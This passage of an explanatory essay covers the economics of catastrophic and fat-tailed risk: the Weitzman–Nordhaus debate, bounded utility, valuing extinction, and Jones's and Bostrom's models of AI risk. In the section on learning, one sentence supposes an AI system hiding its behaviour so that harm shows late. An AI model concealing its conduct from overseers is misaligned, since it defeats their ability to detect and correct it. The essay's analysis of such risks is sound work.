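In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in all his own models. If that function gives absurd answers in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results also depend on an arbitrary choice about those cases. Weitzman repeated that removing the infinity doesn't remove this dependence.

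Nordhaus's test for how much the tail of rare, extreme events matters to a policy is useful whether or not expected losses are infinite. Suppose officials must decide how far from a fault line people may build. They first plan for an earthquake with a 1% chance of happening each year, and get a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis for chances of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance soon settles, the tail hardly matters. If it settles slowly, the tail matters but there is still a best distance, a case Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and beyond, there is no best policy, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes.

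The case for strict climate policy doesn't depend on that last situation. Many economists had taken Nordhaus's DICE results as support for modest controls that tighten gradually. Dietz and Stern (2014) modified DICE to let warming affect economic growth, make damage rise more steeply with temperature, and include climate risk. Their results supported strong controls, even though they kept a high discount rate on future welfare.

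### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

Pindyck argues that the value of extra consumption to people close to death should be very large, perhaps some multiple of the value of a statistical life, but finite. He also argues that once that value is capped, a thin tail can justify stricter policy than a fat one.

In his deliberately simple model, $T$ degrees of warming reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its normal level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. With $\eta = 2$, marginal utility is $(1+T)^2$. He compares an exponential tail with a Pareto tail, both set to give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 for the exponential and infinite for the Pareto. Now suppose marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas then give:

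| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption left | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 14% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 2% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a cap at 6°C, the thin-tailed exponential distribution gives the higher value because it makes moderate warming more likely. It gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C, compared with 23% for the Pareto. If moderate warming is already very damaging, its higher probability matters more than the rare extremes.

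The last column also supports Weitzman, because moving the cap from 6°C to 50°C more than quadruples the answer for the Pareto tail but barely changes it for the exponential. In their 2021 survey of the debate, Conte and Kelly also note that Pindyck's approach leaves the result sensitive to the bound. And thin tails don't always favour strict policy. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), Pindyck fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies. Unless he assumed extreme values, he found that people should generally give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming.

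Other economists have put limits on temperature or on consumption. Conte and Kelly describe one study in which people would pay 3–5% of consumption to avoid all climate damage, for any maximum temperature between 20 and 50°C. That study assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. In another, people would pay 10% a year if consumption could fall no lower than 0.5% of its present level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth of that level.

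The gap between 10% and 99% may matter little for the decision. In a 2017 version of DICE, running the world economy without carbon emissions cost 7.4% of output. If people should pay at least that much to remove the risk, then eliminating emissions is justified under both a finite model and an infinite one. A decision-maker often needs to know only whether preventing a disaster is worth more than the best available precaution costs, and when it clearly is, the exact ceiling doesn't matter.

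### Why an infinite price doesn't mean unlimited spending

Weitzman calculated what people would pay for the *first* guaranteed unit of future consumption. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, objected in 2009 that this price can be infinite even though the best total payment is modest. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, restates their argument. Suppose people move an amount $a$ of today's consumption into the future, where it is certain to arrive. The best amount satisfies

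$$U'(1-a) = \beta\,E\left[U'(C+a)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight people give to the future. At $a = 0$ the right-hand side may be infinite, so people should certainly transfer something. But after any transfer at all, future consumption can never fall below $a$, and its marginal value is finite.

For example, take $\eta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and suppose that future consumption will equal today's except for a 1% chance that it is zero. The first unit transferred to the future is infinitely valuable, yet the best transfer is only about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance is one in a million, the best transfer drops to about 0.6%. Karp showed that the transfer would never exceed half of today's consumption. He also found, in a simple example, that the transfer depends about as much on how people discount the future as on the probability of catastrophe.

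This convincingly answers the claim that society should spend nearly everything, but it depends on a perfectly safe way to send consumption into the future, like a food store that survives any disaster. Millner points out that cutting emissions offers no such guarantee, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that extreme warming remains possible under many policies.

He therefore lets the policy change the probabilities. Suppose the probability density of very high warming $T$ falls as $T^{-g}$, and damage reduces consumption in proportion to $T^{-\gamma}$. Expected welfare is then finite only if

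$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

Spending on emissions cuts may raise $g$, which thins the tail. If some affordable amount raises $g$ enough to make welfare finite, society should spend at least that much. If no affordable amount does, the formula sets no sensible limit on spending short of everything. With DICE's $\gamma$ of 2 and a commonly used model of climate sensitivity, in which $g$ is also 2, welfare is finite only when $\eta$ is below 1.5. With a steeper damage curve that Weitzman estimated, $\eta$ has to be below 1.15.

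So the objection works when a precaution reliably protects people in the worst cases, rather than just making those cases somewhat rarer. Conte and Kelly conclude that nobody knows whether practical measures such as capturing carbon or reflecting sunlight would be that reliable. Nordhaus adds a case in which the tail is irrelevant to the choice between policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their damage would not affect that choice, however enormous it might be.

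### Choosing a utility function to suit the tail

Millner thinks the most robust objections are about how society values catastrophe. Critics can also question Weitzman's statistical assumptions. His conclusion depends, for instance, on how one describes complete ignorance about the spread of consumption growth. One standard method gives his power law, while another, maximum entropy, gives an exponential curve with a thin tail, and there is no decisive reason to prefer either. Even if critics reject his assumptions, a fat tail can arise in other ways.

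The remedy is to match the utility function to the tail, so that the value of what people lose cannot grow faster than its probability shrinks. Millner suggests a function from finance:

$$U(C) = \zeta\left(\nu + \frac{C}{\eta}\right)^{1-\eta}$$

Here $\zeta$ sets the scale and sign. If $\nu$ is zero, the utility function behaves like the usual one. If $\nu$ is positive, people behave as if they always had a little extra consumption, so marginal utility is finite even at zero consumption.

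In an example with a very fat tail, raising $\nu$ from 0.001 to 1 changed Weitzman's price by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further had little effect. A large enough $\nu$ therefore does more than replace an infinite price with a huge one. But Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of $\nu$ from people's behaviour are far above 1 and others are negative, so researchers still don't know whether the real value is large enough.

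Millner also cites a result by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility has any bound, then events below some probability cannot change which of two policies is better, so a choice between policies can be stable even when the estimated welfare of each is not. But if the bound is enormous, that probability may be far too small for the result to help in practice.

A bound that fits individuals may not fit society. Nordhaus inferred from low spending on asteroid defence that people would not pay much to avoid catastrophe. But Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded and some people are much more averse to risk than others. The sum of their utilities can still be infinitely negative, because a tiny group of extremely cautious people dominates it. The example is artificial, but it shows that the size of the bound is partly an ethical decision about how much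 weight to give different people's aversion to risk.

### Learning in time to change course

Nordhaus also objects that people don't have to choose a climate policy once and keep it for two centuries. If temperatures start to rise alarmingly, governments can tighten their policies. Most of the worst outcomes in Weitzman's tail would then never happen, because they depend on people watching disaster approach and doing nothing.

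Conte and Kelly find some support for this. In a 2015 model by Kelly and Tan, a planner learns about climate feedbacks by watching temperatures. Uncertainty justifies larger emissions cuts at first, but observations thin the tail considerably within a few decades, and policy ends up close to what it would have been with full knowledge. In a later model by Hwang and colleagues, some feedbacks are slower, so the planner takes longer to learn but can still correct course, since slow feedbacks also take longer to do damage.

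Weitzman called reliance on mid-course correction "an article of faith". He estimated that about 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so even a government that saw the danger clearly could not quickly undo it. Pindyck notes that cutting emissions also has an irreversible cost, because money spent on insulation or cleaner cars cannot be recovered if the threat proves small. However, that loss is limited to the amount spent.

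The warning signs may also come late. Millner gives a stylised formula for warming $t$ years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, where $S$ is the eventual warming:

$$T(t) = S\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{K\sqrt{t}}{S}\right)\right]$$

For small $t$ this is close to $K\sqrt{t}$, whatever $S$ is. If $K$ is 0.3, warming after 50 years is 1.7°C when $S$ is 5°C and 1.9°C when $S$ is 10°C, so someone looking at noisy temperature records could easily fail to tell the two climates apart. After 1,000 years, warming is 4.3°C in the first case and 6.1°C in the second.

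The same formula also supports the critics because it limits warming at any given date, even if $S$ has no upper limit. Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, found in DICE that fatter tails for climate sensitivity take longer to have their full effect, so the result again depends on how much people care about the distant future. In reply, Weitzman's later analysis, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, shows that expected losses can still become infinite if the discount rate might be close to zero. Millner's simpler reply is that consumption must reach zero at some finite temperature, since people cannot live in a world hot enough to boil their blood, and a climate that warms slowly could eventually reach that temperature.

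Learning is therefore a good reason to expect less harm from the tail only when damage shows early and people can reverse it. A permanent loss of control over AI is irreversible by definition, and if the system hid its behaviour, the damage would not show early either.

### What later evidence did to the climate tail

Nordhaus also thought Weitzman had exaggerated the chance of extreme warming. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, and Nordhaus compared this with averaging the margins of error from one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000. Averaging the margins gives about 0.36, but pooling all the observations gives a margin of 0.02. Weitzman accepted the point in principle but replied that the studies were more like competing models than repeated samples, and that he would find even a 2% chance of warming above 6.4°C disturbing.

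Since then, the evidence has moved towards Nordhaus's position. Conte and Kelly report significant progress in narrowing the range of warming estimates, especially at the top. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) explains that the IPCC's more recent estimate gives a 90% chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes between 2 and 5°C of warming. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C, whereas Weitzman's average of the older studies gave a 5% chance of more than 7°C.

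The shape of the remaining 5% is still unknown. If it follows a Pareto tail with an index of 3, close to the one in Weitzman's 2011 example, the chance of more than 10°C of warming is about 0.6%. If the index is 1, as in the model that Millner used, the chance is 2.5%. Under a normal curve fitted to the same range, it is below one in a trillion. Better evidence has made extreme warming less likely under any given curve, but the estimate still depends heavily on which curve is used.

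Conte and Kelly know of no study that has tested whether the tail falls as a power law or exponentially. Researchers usually report the middle of the distribution and a few upper limits, but a high upper limit can come from either a fat tail or a thin-tailed distribution with a wide spread. The modern temperature record is also short, so scientists have to infer slow feedbacks from fast ones.

Nordhaus tried to set a firm maximum for warming using 400,000 years of data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, but each also affects the other, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. He treated the overstated figure, about 11°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, as an upper bound and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. That would stop temperature alone from making the expected loss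 infinite. But the cutoff still allows 10°C of warming, so it would do little to reassure someone who thinks civilisation would collapse at that point, and it doesn't limit how bad the collapse would be.

### Many catastrophes competing for the same money

If the theorem justified huge spending on climate change, it might also justify huge spending on every other conceivable disaster. Nordhaus warned that people would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", and his list of possible tail events includes asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Weitzman answered that only about half a dozen other threats were serious contenders, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He said each might deserve its own rough calculation, but that was no reason to skip the one for climate change.

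Even a short list of catastrophes creates a problem, because society has to pay for all the precautions out of the same income. Martin and Pindyck analysed this in 2015, and Conte and Kelly describe two opposing effects that other catastrophes have on the value of preventing any one of them. Other catastrophes make the future poorer, which makes consumption saved for it more valuable. But they also leave less for any one catastrophe to destroy, as when hurricanes have already destroyed the buildings that a sea wall would protect. When $\eta$ is above 1, the first effect is stronger, so one threat raises what people should pay to remove another.

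It doesn't follow that they should remove both. In a made-up case, two disasters are each certain to halve future consumption unless people prevent them, and preventing either one costs 40% of today's consumption. Today and the future count equally, and the utility of consumption $C$ is $-1/C$ ($\eta = 2$).

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Future consumption | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
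| Neither | 1.0 | 0.25 | −5.0 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.50 | −3.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.00 | −6.0 |

Preventing one disaster is clearly worthwhile, whether or not the other exists, but preventing both is worse than doing nothing. After paying for the first precaution, people have less to spare today and can expect a better future, so paying for the second is a greater sacrifice and helps them less. An agency that assessed each disaster separately would approve both projects.

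In a simple calibration with seven catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck found that society should avert five. Conte and Kelly say the combined effect of several fat-tailed risks is largely unexplored. A fuller model would have to distinguish disasters that kill people, such as pandemics, from those that mainly destroy buildings and equipment.

### What both sides accept

Neither Weitzman nor Nordhaus thought that society should pay an infinite amount, and both wanted analysts to study extreme outcomes. Nordhaus called tail events "sometimes of extreme importance", and his paper *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) found no universal rule for deciding when benefit-cost analysis applies. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using benefit-cost analysis, try many different assumptions about extremes, and respect any result that held up across them. He also accepted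 that the worst outcomes would probably never happen.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Nordhaus considered the theorem's assumptions too strong to cast doubt on ordinary analysis. Weitzman thought that anyone who assumes a thin tail should have to defend it. He argued that even a policymaker who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should lean towards strict policy, because wrongly ignoring a fat tail does far more damage than wrongly insuring against one.

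Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into PAGE, a climate-economics model, and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail but that discounting could still matter. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reproduces some of the results, which were calculated with losses capped at 99% of consumption. If emissions continue to grow, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is $445 with very little discounting and $346 with more. If governments stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 ppm, the averages are $378 and $224. The US government's estimate from the same model, with a higher discount rate, was about $43. The uncertainty is much larger than any of these differences. In one case, the 90% range is $5 to $1,359.

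### Insurance, precaution or better cost-benefit analysis

Weitzman preferred to treat emissions targets as insurance, which lets people compare the chance of disaster under different targets without first agreeing on its exact cost. They still have to decide how much to pay for each reduction in that chance, and nobody has a figure for civilisation comparable to the cost of rebuilding a house. Frank sees this as the main difficulty with Weitzman's approach, though he argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to include catastrophic risks and be honest about the uncertainty.

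A more radical response is to stop using probabilities. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that people know some extreme climate events could occur but cannot pretend to know how likely they are. Some who share this view favour the precautionary principle, which in its simplest form calls for action against an extreme threat even when nobody can estimate its probability.

Phillips-Robins rejects that principle for government decisions. An official who has to approve or refuse a policy implicitly assumes some probability. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome would also make a regulator refuse a heart drug that is almost certain to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious long-term danger. The principle is also little help when both acting and not acting carry catastrophic risks. Research on new pathogens might prevent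 the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

He proposed a change to Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how US agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. Agencies would still put numbers on catastrophic risks, including the possibility of fat tails. But if the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to make a convincing case in words. One reason is that a claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to come from an error in the analysis than a claim that it will save ten, so officials should give it less weight unless there is good independent evidence.

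This is a sensible check on both exaggerated fears and careless optimism. It is less useful when the two kinds of analysis disagree, for example when the expected loss is huge but the explanation of how it would happen is thin. The White House budget office revised the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to go back to the 2003 version.

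## Putting a value on extinction and other irreversible losses

Weitzman's finite results depended on a ceiling that represented the value of civilisation, and he could only guess at its size. Economists have standard methods for estimating this value, but the answers differ so much that the choice of method can matter more than the estimated probability.

### From one life to eight billion

One method starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies usually put at about $10 million. Multiplying that by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, or about 800 years of the world's output.

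Another method counts the output that extinction would destroy. If the world produces $Y$ a year and people discount the future at a rate $r$, losing that output for ever costs

$$V = \frac{Y}{r}$$

With $Y$ at $100 trillion, the loss is about $3.3 quadrillion at a discount rate of 3% and $10 quadrillion at 1%. It grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. If the economy would have grown at a rate $g$, the denominator becomes $r - g$, so the loss is infinite once $g$ reaches $r$.

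| Method | Total loss | Value of cutting the risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Output, discounted at 3% | $3.3 quadrillion | $3.3 billion |
| Output, discounted at 1% | $10 quadrillion | $10 billion |
| 8 billion lives, scaled to world income | $12 quadrillion | $12 billion |
| 8 billion lives at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |
| A trillion future lives at $10 million | $10,000 quadrillion | $10 trillion |

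The third row adjusts for the $10 million figure being American. Output per person is about $86,000 in the United States, according to Gilson (2026), but about $12,500 worldwide on these assumptions. Lowering the value of a life in proportion gives about $1.5 million per life. This adjustment removes most of the gap between counting lives and counting output at 1%, but it makes a poor person's death count for less than a rich person's, which many people would refuse to accept in a calculation about saving everyone.

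The last row leaves out discounting and uses a figure of a trillion future people. That number is arbitrary, and someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years could defend a far larger one.

### Why a value for small risks may not scale up

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for *small* changes in their risk of death. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is already more than a year's economic output per person. Few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and many would not accept any sum in exchange for dying. Because people can pay only a limited amount but might demand an unlimited one, neither amount gives a natural price for extinction.

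Frank raises two ethical objections to the "value of statistical civilization". First, it may not be legitimate to infer the value of a life from how people behave around ordinary dangers. Second, even if it is, the value of civilisation may not be the sum of the lives in it. A worker's choice to accept higher pay for a riskier job is some evidence of how that worker weighs money against danger, but not of how much it matters that humanity continues.

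Including future people deals with part of the second objection but creates a political problem. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the usual argument from future generations "overshoots" because it implies that people today should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if this requires extreme sacrifices from them. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They also think governments don't need it, since standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than they do now.

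### What bounds on utility do

A utility function can have a lower bound, an upper bound or both. A lower bound limits how much weight a catastrophe can be given. If the worst possible outcome counts as a loss of 1,000 years' income, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of it is worth at most a thousandth of a year's income, however terrible the outcome is. An upper bound limits how much harm a gain can make up for, so beyond some point no amount of extra wealth justifies a further risk of disaster.

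The function that economists use most often has only one of these limits when $\eta$, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's model, is above 1. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it with an added constant $\bar{u}$, so that being alive can be better than being dead:

$$u(C) = \bar{u} + \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives death a utility of zero and sets average American consumption, about $40,000 a year, equal to 1. He chooses $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which roughly matches $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. With $\eta = 2$ this gives

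$$u(C) = 7 - \frac{1}{C}$$

An average American has a utility of 6. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, while death would lower it to 0. Someone offered infinite consumption in place of today's consumption for ever should therefore refuse if the offer carries a risk of death above one in seven.

As consumption falls towards zero, the function falls without limit, which is why Weitzman's result was infinite. Jones avoids this by treating extinction as everybody's death, with a utility of zero, rather than as a fall in consumption. But under his formula, life is still worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living, so the formula is a poor guide to what the world's population would choose.

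### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In the first of Jones's models, AI makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ of 10% a year but also brings a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, $T$, to run it. After that, the danger ends and consumption stays at its new level. The best choice maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors:

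$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(C_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{u(C)}{C\,u'(C)} < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If $\delta$ is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

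How long that takes depends almost entirely on the utility function:

| Utility function | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic ($\eta = 1$) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| $\eta = 2$ | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| $\eta = 3$ | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so large enough gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\eta = 2$, further risk is no longer worthwhile once consumption has risen 57%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all under any of the three functions. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

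His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in exchange for faster growth or immediate infinite consumption, with or without a halving of the death rate.

| $\eta$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
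|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% is half of the one-in-seven limit described earlier because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit without the risk. When $\eta$ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth. Longer lives make a much bigger difference because they are measured in the same units as the risk of death and aren't limited by the upper bound on the value of consumption.

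Caring more about the future, which means using a lower discount rate, can reduce or increase the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because the gamble risks an endless future for a finite gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in Jones's example. That result depends partly on an assumption about population as well as one about medicine. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he assumes instead that the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the limit is 50%.

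A journal published the paper the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Houlden's reply for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds growth without AI to the first model. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people can get richer without taking it. Houlden also looks at pausing AI to make it safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for those results. In the corrected results, a pause is best in some cases where it was not in the original.

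Jones also acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and the acceptable level of risk would be lower if the model reflected that view.

### Counting only the people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He counts only people who already exist and asks whether launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would raise their life expectancy. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life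 expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit comes from treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. With a discount rate of 3% a year and constant death rates, the limit falls to about 44%, and it would fall further if people valued their tenth century less than their first. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might live later. Häggström's *full speed ahead* calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

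Bostrom's fuller models include the option of delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is usually a few years at most. It is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying of other causes. It is longest when the pace of research is between these extremes. If the starting risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. These results are more useful than the 97% figure, since governments and companies can choose when to build a system as well as whether to.

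### What to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. In his main example, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

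By the time the risk arrives, a typical person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. A shortcut formula then gives the share of GDP to spend each year:

$$0.5 \times 1\% \times 120 - \frac{1}{0.5 \times 10} = 0.60 - 0.20 = 40\%$$

The first term is the value of the lives that spending could save, and the second adjusts for how well the spending works. The shortcut assumes that giving up consumption never becomes more painful and that each extra dollar of safety spending achieves nearly as much as the one before. Without those assumptions, the answer is 15.8%. The gap shows how misleading a price that holds for small changes can be when applied to large ones.

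Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share to spend is 8.3%. If people also count one future generation as large as the present one, the value at stake triples, but the best share rises only from 15.8% to 29.5% because people still have to live on what is left. For a decision like this, an error in the ceiling matters less than in the table of one-in-a-million risks.

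Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has good evidence on how much a dollar of spending reduces the risk, so the spread of results is more useful to a finance minister than the average. In Gilson's article, Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

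### Recklessness, timidity or going in circles

These calculations use risks of around 1% or more. With much smaller probabilities, both bounded and unbounded value become harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in $10^{21}$, and the person dies that night.

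Someone who takes every swap is *reckless*, meaning they would give up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Expected value theory implies recklessness whenever value has no upper bound.

Someone who refuses a swap at some point may be *timid*. For example, a timid person might prefer a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity in small steps. Suppose a winning raffle ticket triggers a device that saves 1,000 people. A new device would save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it would fail and save only 999. The new device seems clearly better. The next device saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails, and after 1,000 such improvements the device saves a vast number or, when it fails, nobody. A timid person must turn down one of these improvements, even though each saves ten times as many people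 when the device works and only one fewer when it fails.

The remaining option is to deny *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The dying person could then say that every swap is an improvement but that the last ticket is no better than the first. But someone who prefers the first ticket to the last could pay a small fee for each swap, pay again to get the first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money.

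For unbounded harms, the relevant versions of recklessness and timidity concern losses. A negatively reckless government would accept a certain disaster, however large, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A negatively timid government sets a limit on how bad any loss can count as being. If it treats the death of 8 billion people as the worst possible loss, it would choose a 0.99% chance of destroying 8 trillion future lives over a 1% chance of destroying 8 billion. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

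### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless option and illustrates it with a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life by giving out malaria bednets. Another would fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, with perhaps a 1-in-$10^{100}$ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, though Wilkinson admits that choosing it goes against his own intuition.

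He replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson's positive arguments don't assume that expected value theory is true. One is that people who reject long shots may have to let remote events decide present choices. If total value has an upper limit, the worth of helping someone today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Another is that such people may prefer the safe option now while knowing that learning more about some distant civilisation would make them prefer the risky one, whatever they learned. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*,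 he later defended the Egypt argument against other philosophers' objections.

These are real problems for anyone who wants a bound, but recklessness has one that is at least as serious in practice. It makes any guaranteed finite benefit worth less than the slightest chance of an infinite one, so anyone who can describe a possible infinite outcome can override every other consideration. Being unsure about recklessness is also not an easy way to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas show that a person who uses expected utility to weigh rival theories, and gives recklessness any credence at all, ends up acting recklessly.

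### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends doing this however large the outcome, arguing that people who pursue long shots will very probably end up worse off for no good reason.

Ignoring very unlikely outcomes is difficult because the result depends on what counts as one possibility. Suppose an agency ignores everything less likely than 1 in 10,000, and an AI takeover has a probability of 1 in 5,000. If the risk register lists the takeover as a single row, the agency must plan for it. If analysts split it into three equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in 15,000 and the agency ignores all three. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to this dependence on how people describe the world. He adds that below the threshold,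 people become indifferent to both an outcome's probability and its severity.

Beckstead and Thomas partly fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole distribution, except to break ties, instead of ignoring individual outcomes. Splitting a scenario then makes no difference. But most of the damage from an unbounded harm lies in the extreme end, so the fix ignores the outcomes that made the problem worth studying.

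Even people who ignore tiny probabilities may need to consider existential risk from AI. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are rough opinions, but they are far higher than one in $10^{21}$. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen rejects the argument that people who discount small probabilities can dismiss existential risks as too improbable to matter.

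An organisation deciding whether to take a single precaution also has to deal with tiny probabilities. An extra safety test might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That reduction is worth $80 million if extinction costs $80 quadrillion and $3.3 million if it costs $3.3 quadrillion, so a $20 million test is worth running at the first valuation but not the second. If every company rounded its own contribution down to zero, none would run the test, although together they might reduce the risk noticeably.

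Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can reasonably set it aside when huge values lead to paradox. Most officials would probably do this, but his argument doesn't help them decide how large a value has to be before they stop trusting the calculation.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

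These disputes are all about the size of a loss. Whether people can undo it is a separate question, and a small permanent harm may call for more caution than a large temporary one. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when people expect to learn more later, an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked drawback, because it removes the chance to act on what they learn. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, now called option value, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

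A made-up example shows the size of the effect. An AI system will run for ten years. It has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10 a year, and a 20% chance of being harmful and causing a loss of 30 a year. People find out which it is after one year, whether they launch the system or only study it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, and nobody can switch it off | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
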